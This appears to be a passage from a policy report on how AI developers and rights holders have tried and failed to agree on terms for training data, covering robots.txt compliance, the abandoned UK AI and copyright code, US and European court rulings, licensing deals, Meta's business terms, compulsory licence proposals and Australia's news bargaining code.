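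Kelley's AI signal and the Global Privacy Control each came from one side of a dispute. Privacy advocates and their allies designed the Global Privacy Control to invoke a right that California had already created. The companies that would have to obey the AI signal chose its scope themselves, and American law has no equivalent right to refuse AI training.

### Whether crawlers obey without a duty

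Robots.txt is the best test of the claim that a signal fails unless companies have a legal duty to obey it. Its legal force is weak in the United States. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented the file, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Its legal force is stronger in Europe because the copyright opt-out has legal effect and signatories of the EU's AI code promise to follow robots.txt.

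Researchers at Duke University studied 130 self-identified bots in the university's web logs over 40 days in 2025, changing the robots.txt rules to see how the bots reacted. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. This is stronger evidence than most because the researchers controlled the rules, though it comes from one institution's sites.

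TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimated that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Even by this estimate, most requests complied. TollBit benefits if publishers stop trusting robots.txt, and its customers may not be typical websites.

Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, ran a test in 2025. It created new websites, barred all crawlers in each site's robots.txt file and asked AI assistants what the sites contained. OpenAI's assistant read the file and stopped. Perplexity, an AI search company, returned details from the sites, and Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

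Part of the disagreement is over what robots.txt covers. Perplexity says in its documentation that its fetcher generally ignores the file when a user has requested a page, and OpenAI says in its own that the rules may not apply in that case. TollBit may therefore be counting as violations some requests that the companies never promised to avoid. The AI Preferences group has the same dispute over material "directly provided by the user".

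A voluntary signal can last when both sides benefit from it. Search engines have largely obeyed robots.txt for decades without a clear legal duty, because they want continued access and site owners want visitors. An AI assistant that answers from a page without sending anyone to it gives the site owner much less, so the owner has more reason to refuse and the developer has more to lose by complying. Do Not Track had the same weakness, since advertisers got nothing in return for honouring it.

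Site owners can also block a crawler that ignores their preferences, but only if they can detect the violation. At the Montreal meeting, Thomson pointed out that a server can detect whether a crawler requested a page, and asked how anyone would test whether a company had respected a preference about how the page is used. Under the new signals, a site can let a company fetch a page for search but not train on it. The site's logs would look the same whether or not the company complied, so enforcing even a binding law would require some way to inspect what the company trained on.

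## The United Kingdom's AI and copyright code: a dispute over existing law

In 2023 the British government brought creators and AI developers together to write a code on licences, although they disagreed about whether developers needed licences at all. Writing such a code is harder than publishing a signal refusing AI training, which a website can do before anyone has decided whether developers must legally obey it. The government gave up eight months after the first meeting, and at the end of 2026 Britain has neither a code nor a new law on AI training.

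### From a new exception to a code

In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government's copyright body, decided to extend Britain's text and data mining exception from non-commercial research to commercial uses, including AI development. Copyright owners could not have refused, even by contract, as Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright law* explains. This made the plan more generous to developers than the EU's opt-out rule. Music companies and publishers objected, and the government dropped it.

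Sir Patrick Vallance, who was reviewing the regulation of digital technologies, then recommended that the government clarify how intellectual property law relates to generative AI. Ministers accepted the recommendation on 15 March 2023 but did not say what the law required, leaving the question to the industries that disagreed about it. They announced instead that the IPO would produce a code "by the summer", according to Slaughter and May's *Code of practice on copyright and artificial intelligence*.

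### The working group and its terms

The IPO chaired the working group, which first met on 5 June 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Stability AI from the technology side, and Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency from the creative side. Getty was suing Stability AI at the time. Officials from the culture department, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the competition regulator attended as observers.

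The terms of reference required the group to identify creators' concerns about AI firms' use of their work and the barriers those firms faced in getting access to it, then set out what each side should commit to. According to the law firm CMS, the government intended that an AI firm that committed to the code could expect a rights holder to offer it a reasonable licence. That is attractive to a firm that thinks it needs a licence, but a firm that thinks it can lawfully train without one would be making commitments in return for an offer to sell it something it thinks it doesn't need.

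The government warned that legislation "could be considered" but did not say what it would contain, which side would gain from it or when it might come.

Under the terms, members did not have to endorse the result, personally or for their employers, so every firm could decide later whether to adopt it. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which stops participants from revealing who said what. The IPO published the terms and a list of members, but no minutes or agendas. The Wolters Kluwer article criticised the IPO for choosing members without an open call and for leaving outsiders unable to tell whether the sides had found any middle ground. Privacy may have helped members speak frankly, but most of the evidence about the talks now comes from what members and ministers told Parliament.

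### Two readings of the same law

Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, gave the rights holders' reading of the law in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 7 November. He said that developers copy works when they collect, store and process them, and that a commercial firm needs permission for each copy. He also said developers had used Books3, a set of 120,000 pirated books. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright academic at Brunel University who represented neither side, agreed that this kind of copying needs a licence, as did Richard Mollet of RELX, a company that publishes research and also builds AI tools.

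Developers told the committee's inquiry that they had a right to mine publicly available works they had accessed legally, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned*. They might also invoke an exception for temporary copies that a technical process requires. Conway argued that this exception could not apply because books have economic value, but the statutory test is whether the temporary copy has independent economic significance. That test is narrower, and publishers are less certain to win on it.

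A developer could also say that it had made its copies abroad. Google, Amazon and Meta had told the committee that they sought to comply with intellectual property law, and Mollet suggested that they might mean American law. So the two sides disagreed about what British law required and how much it mattered for a model trained in another country.

Ministers would not choose between the readings. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November that copying a protected work without permission is generally an infringement unless an exception applies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He added that the answer could vary between models, because copyright does not protect the information in a work. When the committee's chair asked for a formal statement of how the government interpreted the law, Camrose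 was reluctant, since a statement that fitted one use might not fit another. He also said the government was waiting for the courts to interpret the law, but a few minutes later denied wanting to give that impression.

Almost any useful clause would have favoured one side's reading of existing law. If the code had committed developers to seek licences for commercial training, it would have supported the claim that their earlier unlicensed copying was unlawful. If it had committed them only to respect owners' objections, rights holders would have been accepting an opt-out when they believed the law already required developers to ask first.

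Lawyers usually handle such problems with a clause stating that the parties admit nothing by signing. The American memorandum on copyright alerts similarly left open whether a participating provider had met its legal duties. Such a clause can protect each side's position in court, but it cannot make the practical terms neutral, because a code either leads developers to pay for material or lets them carry on without paying.

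### Missed dates and the end of the talks

In August 2023 Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code expected this autumn* reported that the code, which had missed its summer target, was now expected in the autumn. The group last met as a whole on 12 October. It had asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business.

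At the November hearing, Conway said technology companies had "still not acknowledged that copyright applies" and predicted that the process would "run aground" unless they did. Conway still supported the talks but wanted a "legislative handbrake" in case they failed. Mollet was more hopeful and asked the peers, "Are we that far apart?" RELX had interests on both sides, so it may have found the gap easier to bridge than a publisher or an AI laboratory would.

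Three weeks later Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had hoped to have a code by the end of the year, but that participants on both sides had asked it not to go ahead until they had argued the matter out. Stalling by developers therefore does not fully explain the delay. Rights holders also preferred more talks to a quick text, perhaps because they feared a code that conceded their legal position.

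In January 2024 the government was still promising to report on the code early that year, according to Copyright Agency's *UK code of practice on copyright and AI* (2024). In its report of 2 February, the Lords committee accepted that the legalities were complex but thought "the principles remain clear" (quoted in Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report on Gen AI urges copyright compliance and licensing*, 2024). The committee wanted ministers to prepare a definitive solution, including legislation if necessary, if the talks had not succeeded by spring.

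The *Financial Times* reported on 5 February that the government had shelved the code. The government confirmed this the next day, saying the working group would "not be able to agree an effective voluntary code". An IPO spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that the group had been a valuable forum but the discussions had "been challenging".

That afternoon the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave evidence to the peers. Baroness Wheatcroft asked where the big technology companies had refused to cooperate. Donelan replied only that the two sectors had different perspectives on what would benefit them, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). When the chair suggested that copyright principles still stood, Donelan said the government needed a solution that worked for both sectors.

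### Common ground on transparency

Donelan said the talks had found some "commonality", particularly on transparency. The government would explore ways for rights holders to learn whether developers had used their work. It had not ruled out legislation, but Donelan thought getting the policy right mattered more than acting quickly.

Supporters of transparency proposed very different versions of it. Conway wanted, at a minimum, any author to be able to ask whether a model had been trained on their books and get an answer. The Publishers Association went further and proposed a searchable central record. Technology companies, in their later responses to the government, preferred high-level, industry-led commitments.

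The level of detail determines whether disclosure has legal consequences. If a developer reveals that it trained on a pirated copy of a particular novel, the novelist can demand payment or sue, but if it says only that it used "books and other public text", the novelist has no basis for doing either. The two sides could therefore agree that developers should be more open without agreeing on anything that would change their legal positions.

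In May 2024 the committee called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" (Computer Weekly, *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*). Donelan (2024) replied that a solution might need new technical tools as well as legal clarification, which Vallance had recommended more than a year earlier. The Conservatives lost the general election that July without publishing the proposals they had promised in February.

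### The opt-out proposal

The UK's new Labour government published *Copyright and AI* (2024), a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government set out four options and stated which one it preferred.

| Option | Content | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | The unresolved dispute of 2023 |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | The rights holders' reading, written into statute |
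| 2 | A broad exception for data mining | The abandoned plan of 2022 |
| 3 (preferred) | An exception with an opt-out, plus transparency measures | The EU's rule |

The government received 11,520 responses, most of which rejected its preferred option. Creative businesses and individual artists said that an exception would let AI firms learn from their work without paying and then compete with them, and that opting out would be impractical. Some AI firms and researchers objected that the proposal was more restrictive than the rules in other countries, so it would not attract developers to Britain.

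The UK government acknowledged that most responses came from the creative side and that many used template letters. The total is therefore better evidence of how strongly and effectively creators had organised than of what the wider public thought. The AI side's objections matter more for the code, because developers had no reason to bargain hard for a reform that offered them less than they could already get by training in the United States.

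### Parliament and the reporting duty

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. It dealt mainly with other uses of data, but peers saw a chance to legislate on AI. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, led an effort to make developers disclose the copyright works they used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times in 2025, and the government used its Commons majority to remove them.

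The bill became law in June 2025 without the duty. The compromise required the government to publish an economic impact assessment, a report on the use of copyright works in AI development and an interim progress statement. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traces this requirement to the creative industries' rejection of the opt-out. The requirement placed no obligation on AI developers, and missing the deadline would have embarrassed only the government, so it was not a statutory backstop.

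### New working groups and "best practice"

The government convened new working groups in July 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ministers held the first of three initial meetings on 16 July and intended to agree the terms of reference with the participants. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned in Out-Law News that "working groups have been tried before" and had failed.

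The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists 18 organisations at the first meeting, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Sony Music and *The Guardian*. The IETF's AI Preferences group attended too. Another 12 came a week later, among them Google, Microsoft, the actors' union Equity and the Association of Photographers. In Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2026), the minister Ian Murray called the groups successful and said they had included some independent creators. He described their task as considering all the options. They did not have to agree on a code, so the lack of one is not another collapse.

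The parties had not moved much closer by March 2026. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), published on 6 March, urged ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and put licensing first. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee also wanted more detailed disclosure than the summaries required by the EU's AI Act. The technology trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the committee's recommendations and asked for more clarity on how to encourage data mining.

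On 18 March, the government published the report the Act required, in which it dropped its preference for the opt-out. It said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would meet its objectives, and it had only limited evidence about how copyright affected AI investment. It also declined to intervene in the licensing market.

The "best practice" the government proposed on transparency could inform later legislation, but it is a smaller undertaking than the 2023 code, which would have asked firms to sign up to specific commitments. Developers could ignore the best practice without any agreement having failed.

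The government's 15 May reply to the Lords committee largely repeated this position, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Baroness Keeley, by then the committee's chair, welcomed the end of the government's preference for an opt-out and asked it to create the conditions for licensing (quoted in Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)).

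Ministers went slightly further in the August reply to Phelan's petition, saying they would consider a statutory duty to disclose as part of a review of how creators control their work online. They had not yet decided what information creators would find useful or what developers could reasonably provide, questions the 2023 group might have answered.

### Who is responsible

By autumn 2026 it was unclear which minister would make the decision. In July the government appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, in World IP Review, pointed out that the announcement did not mention intellectual property. In a September letter, Narayan (2026) gave the Cabinet Office as the minister's department. But the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had answered the petition in August,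 and the culture department represented the creative industries.

On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray, now the minister for creative industries. In the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked which minister and department led on AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital copies of people's faces and voices, which it had planned for that summer, and when it would publish its review of creators' control. She wanted answers by 30 October. Confusion over who leads the policy did not cause the collapse in 2024, when two departments openly shared it, but it makes any threat of legislation less believable.

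### A weak threat or an unbridgeable dispute

One explanation for the collapse is that the government never gave the parties enough reason to agree. The code missed one deadline after another without consequences for anyone. Camrose undermined the threat of legislation by telling peers that it risked sending developers overseas. In terms of the settlement inequality, developers could expect a low chance of an adverse rule while they gained from every month of delay.

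Both sides may also have expected to do better in Parliament than in the talks. In 2022 developers had seen the government propose the exception they wanted, and rights holders had then seen it back down under pressure. Neither side was worried by the vague phrase "legislation could be considered", because each could imagine a law it would like.

A weak threat alone should lead to a weak code, but the British group published no text at all, even though its members did not have to endorse one. The more likely reason is that a weak code would have hurt rights holders. If they had accepted a few promises about openness without any mention of licences, developers could have presented the code as the industry's agreed standard for lawful training.

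This makes the dispute over the law a better explanation of why the talks produced nothing. It also fits the forecast Conway made three months before the government confirmed the collapse, although Conway spoke for one side and had an interest in blaming the other. The opt-out proposal was a much more definite legislative threat than anything the working group had faced, yet it brought the two sides no closer.

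Calling the dispute "unbridgeable" is too strong, because firms can make deals without agreeing on the law. The government's 2026 report describes a growing market in which rights holders license work to AI developers. A licence covers a particular collection of works and can leave everything else open, whereas the code had to set terms for an entire trade, including work that developers had already copied and owners they had never dealt with.

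The courts may narrow the dispute, but slowly. Getty lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave some points unresolved. Ministers could have narrowed the dispute sooner by stating their view of the law, as Conway and the Lords committee both asked, though that view would not have bound judges or covered training in the United States. A British threat has limited force against foreign developers unless Parliament attaches conditions to the models they sell in Britain.

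Ministers had one chance to legislate on a point where the talks had made progress. In 2025 the Lords backed a disclosure duty, which would have left open whether training needs a licence, and both sides had said they favoured transparency. If the duty had become law, developers would have had a reason to negotiate its details, because an official might otherwise have written them. The government removed the duty from the bill, and a year later told Phelan's petitioners that it was considering a disclosure duty.

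## Lawsuits and private licences for AI training data

Britain has no code on AI training, so a developer and a rights holder who disagree about payment can go to court, sign a private contract or carry on without an agreement. The United States has no code either, and rights holders there often sue. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by late August 2026 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026), up from 65 in December 2025.

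### American rulings on training

The largest payment so far came from a case about pirated books. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use covered training the company's Claude models on books and scanning printed books it had bought. It did not cover the millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to build a permanent library.

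Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement's administrators expected to make the first payments by 15 November (PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026)).

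Statutory damages for copyright infringement usually start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For 482,000 books, the total could have been from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The payment settles claims over past copying and does not license future training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer in a case that thirteen authors brought against Meta, but for very different reasons. The authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. Contreras (2026), a law professor, blamed their loss on "poor lawyering". Chhabria thought that better-prepared authors would often win, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of those books closely copies the authors' work. Lawyers call this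 theory market dilution. Alsup had rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more competing authors.

The judges also disagree on whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria said it does not, since an owner could claim a lost fee for any copying. The trial judge in a third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, counted harm to the potential market for AI training data. If higher courts take that view, each licence a developer buys will make its unlicensed copying harder to defend.

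*Ross* was the first case on AI training and fair use to be argued in a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages of varying relevance. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

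On 29 September 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, and also noted that Ross's program generated no new text. The suits against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta differ on these points and involve more creative works, as Jahner (2026) had pointed out before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*.

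Rights holders still saw the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. Madigan (2026) made that case for their lobby group, the Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argued that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

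The next decision on chatbots may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the outside briefs in its defence, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

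### European rulings

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. A Munich court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that memorising them was a form of copying. It ruled that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because storing a song goes beyond analysing it. The court held OpenAI liable for damages without fixing a sum, and OpenAI appealed.

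A week earlier the High Court in London had rejected Getty's copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model did not store any of Getty's pictures. The two rulings differ partly because the GEMA court had seen the model in its case reproduce the lyrics.

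In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, holding that LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, could copy one of his photographs under the mining exceptions. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated copying in plain English, which the court did not consider machine-readable enough in 2021. So German law lets a developer collect works that carry no valid opt-out, but the developer may still be liable if its model memorises them. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on AI training by the end of November 2026, although its adviser had given an opinion in the Google case.

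### What licences cost and who gets one

Developers have bought licences while arguing in court that they do not need them. Most of the contracts are confidential, and the best-known prices come from press reports and company statements.

| Developer and licensor | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Google and Reddit | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
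| Amazon and *The New York Times* | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author |

These deals are not directly comparable. News licences often cover showing current articles in a chatbot's answers as well as training, and Reddit sells continuous access to its users' posts. The HarperCollins price is the most useful for authors because it applies to a single book and each author could refuse the deal.

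Some licences came from lawsuits. The three major record companies sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By August 2026, two of the three had settled with Udio and one with Suno. The settlements came with plans for licensed music services.

A collective licence could cover owners who are too small to negotiate. A collecting society offers developers one contract for all its members' works and divides the income among them. In 2024 the German society GEMA proposed a licence that would give its members 30% of a music generator's net income. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched a licence for AI music in 2025. In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency has been developing a licence for authors and publishers who cannot make their own deals. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set terms and are paid according to use. This lowers the cost of contracting,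 but each publisher still bargains alone.

Suppose a small publisher owns ten books worth $5,000 each to a developer, and each side's lawyers charge $30,000 to negotiate a contract. The licence is worth $50,000 but would cost $60,000 to negotiate, so nobody offers one. For a publisher with 10,000 similar books, the licence would be worth $50 million, and the same legal bill would be negligible.

Publishers have modest expectations of income from AI licensing. In a Reuters Institute survey of news executives published in January 2026, 20% expected substantial income, 49% a minor contribution and 20% none. The respondents were mostly senior people at established organisations, so the survey probably overstates the prospects of local papers.

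Individual writers often lack the information to ask for payment. The British collecting society ALCS surveyed more than 13,000 of them in 2024, and 77% did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. The Anthropic settlement also left out many owners, because it covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in the United States in time. The company had downloaded over seven million pirated files, and although some of those not covered were duplicates, authors who never registered received nothing.

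### Meta's terms for business accounts

A company that controls access to an audience may get a licence without paying. On 15 October 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that Meta was changing its terms for business accounts. One clause authorised Meta to use automated software to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with a customer's products or services. Another sentence allowed Meta to use the content to develop and train its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026).

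Meta's new business terms were due to take effect on 30 October. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) observed that a publisher could apparently refuse them only by deleting its accounts, and suggested that the contract would also protect Meta if courts rejected its fair use defence. Critics in the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) said Meta would have applied the change to all business clients without paying them. Meta had been paying several large news organisations for content since December 2025.

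Within two days Meta deleted the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". Publishers said this did not address their concerns. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,000 American publishers, had called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". On 22 October publisher associations around the world sent protest letters and urged lawmakers to act. Meta replied that it was merging overlapping documents, that its crawling would not change and that site owners could still use robots.txt (Guaglione (2026), in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*).

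The next day Meta postponed the terms to 20 November. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), said this followed "active engagement" between its officials and the company. On 28 October Meta promised a full consultation with the industry. Two days later the CMA opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Ten Norwegian media organisations went to court, and judges in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary injunctions. On 5 November Meta paused the change indefinitely (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

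Publishers acted together more quickly against Meta's clause than they usually do over licences, because private deals divide publishers whereas the clause threatened all of them on the same date. Few could credibly threaten to leave, although a Norwegian local paper and an American one said they would. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the British publishers' association, accused Meta of "holding news publishers over a barrel" (Brooker, 2026, *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*).

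Bamber's association asked the government to back the regulator, the CMA, in using Britain's newer digital markets law. The CMA has only limited powers under that law against firms it has not designated, and it has not designated Meta. It used the older Competition Act instead, under which it must first prove that Meta is dominant.

Meta's pause left its existing terms in force, and its advertiser terms already allow it to crawl advertisers' websites, including for AI training, according to Southern (2026), *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. Meta also runs the consultation, so it decides when the talks end and what to do with the answers.

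### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent if they pay a rate that a public body sets. For AI training, it would remove the question that stopped the British talks, whether developers need permission, and leave only the price to be decided.

A committee convened by India's commerce ministry proposed a licence of this kind in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to and would owe royalties once they earned money from the resulting system. A government-appointed body would set the rates, and a single collecting organisation would distribute the money, including to creators who do not belong to a collecting society. The committee argued that this would save start-ups from negotiating thousands of contracts and pay creators who could not monitor an opt-out.

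Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented as a member of the committee. It wanted a free exception for data mining with an opt-out, and considered mandatory royalties a tax on innovation. Developers also object to any national scheme because they would pay for training in one country that they may regard as lawful and free in another. Many Indian rights holders objected to losing the power to refuse permission.

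Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026)). In September a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to allow such training (Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026)).

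By November the government had published no draft law. According to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), the government was considering a statutory licence, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society's contract also covers copyright owners who are not members, though they can usually withdraw. Quotas appear to mean that a developer would gain legal protection after signing a set number of deals. Owners outside those deals could then be left unpaid and unable to sue.

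Rights holders opposed all of these options. In an October letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and its allies complained that the government would be "flipping the default" by letting developers take work unless its owners objected. They also predicted lower prices and the end of voluntary licensing. The Digital Creators Coalition added that the plans would break Australia's treaty obligations.

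The complaint about prices is plausible. A fund of $100 million divided equally among the 10.8 million works in the New York litigation would pay about $9 a work. The Anthropic settlement paid about $3,000 a book, but that was compensation for piracy, and nobody would pay as much for every article on the web. The claim that voluntary licensing would end is less certain, because developers would still need contracts for archives behind paywalls and for fast access to news. An illustrator whom no developer will ever approach may be better off with a small payment than with a right to refuse that they cannot enforce.

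### Whether rulings bring a code closer

Alsup's ruling brought the two sides closer to agreeing on their chances in court over pirated books. Anthropic settled within about three months, and developers now have a price for the legal risk of using such books.

Estimates about training itself have moved much less. In February, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use. It also found sharp disagreement on other questions and did not expect final answers in 2026. Rulings since then have not provided any.

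Lawsuits also increase the amount at stake. Suppose rulings narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, while large settlements raise the amount at stake from 100 to 250. Their valuations of the claim still differ by 50, so they are no nearer a deal. Settlements can also leave the law unclear, as when Anthropic's settlement ended its case before an appeals court could review Judge Alsup's view of training.

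A clear ruling would make a code on payment more likely only if rights holders won. If Stein and the appeals courts hold that training is fair use, American developers will have little reason to offer anything, like internet providers after *Cox*. If they hold the opposite, developers will need permission from millions of owners, and a code with standard terms would save them money.

A code on where training data comes from now looks easier to agree on. Developers already face large damages for using pirated copies, so promising not to use them and to keep records would add little burden. Agreeing on payment is harder because the largest publishers already have licences or lawsuits and would gain less from a code than the small publishers and artists who have neither.

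## Payment for news: from voluntary talks to arbitration and a levy

Australia has pushed harder than most countries for online platforms and news publishers to agree on payment for news. In 2019 the government asked the two industries to negotiate voluntary codes. Four months later it dropped the request and began preparing a law that could force the platforms into arbitration. In August 2026 Parliament added a levy on the largest platforms, which they can reduce by paying publishers.

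### The voluntary stage

The request followed an inquiry by the ACCC, which published its final report on digital platforms on 26 July 2019. The regulator found that Google and Facebook had become unavoidable trading partners for many news businesses. A newspaper that left Google would lose many of its readers, but its departure would barely affect Google.

On 12 December 2019 the government asked the ACCC to convene talks on voluntary codes. The parties had until November 2020 to agree, and the government said it might impose a code if they failed. The platforms had little reason to hurry, because if there was no deal they could keep showing headlines and links without paying for them.

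The ACCC soon advised that the two sides were very unlikely to agree on payment. On 20 April 2020 the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, ended the voluntary process seven months early and told the ACCC to draft a mandatory code. The pandemic had also cut publishers' advertising income, making the government less willing to wait.

Statements the following month support the ACCC's forecast. Google said it had earned about A$10 million in 2019 from advertisements beside news-related searches in Australia. Peter Costello, chairman of the media company Nine, wanted Google and Facebook to pay publishers A$600 million a year. Neither figure was a formal offer, but a working group was unlikely to close such a wide gap when Google and Facebook could keep the status quo by doing nothing.

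### How the 2021 code works

The government introduced its bill on 9 December 2020. Dearman and Pyburne, in *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill*, a digest for members of parliament, explained that platforms would have to give publishers certain information, avoid discriminating between them and bargain over payment. In its final form, the code has five steps:

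1. The Treasurer designates a platform company and the services the code will cover, after considering whether the company has a significant bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses.
2. A news business registers with ACMA, the media regulator. It normally needs annual revenue above A$150,000, an Australian audience, professional editorial standards and a focus on what the Act calls core news, which covers public affairs.
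3. The registered business notifies the platform that it wants to bargain, alone or in a group. Both sides must then negotiate in good faith.
4. If they have not agreed on payment after three months, they enter mediation, which normally lasts no more than two months.
5. If mediation fails, an arbitration panel decides the payment. Each side submits one final offer and the panel must choose one of them, unless it finds that both would seriously harm the public interest.

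The panel considers what each side gains from the news appearing on the platform, what the news costs to produce and whether a payment would unduly burden the platform's business. It sets a lump sum, so the platform does not owe more when users click more links.

### Why final offers move closer together

An ordinary arbitrator may choose a figure between the two sides' positions, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, so an exaggerated offer is more likely to lose.

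Suppose a panel will value a publisher's news at between A$5 million and A$15 million a year, with every figure in that range equally likely, and will choose whichever offer is closer to its valuation. The platform offers A$5 million. The table shows what the publisher can expect from different demands.

| Publisher's demand | Chance that the panel chooses it | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| A$12 million | 65% | A$9.55 million |
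| A$15 million | 50% | A$10 million |
| A$20 million | 25% | A$8.75 million |
| A$25 million | 0% | A$5 million |

The publisher does best by asking for A$15 million, and the platform would pay more on average if it offered nothing than if it offered A$5 million. If an ordinary arbitrator split the difference, a demand for A$25 million would bring in A$15 million, so the publisher would have a strong incentive to ask for that much.

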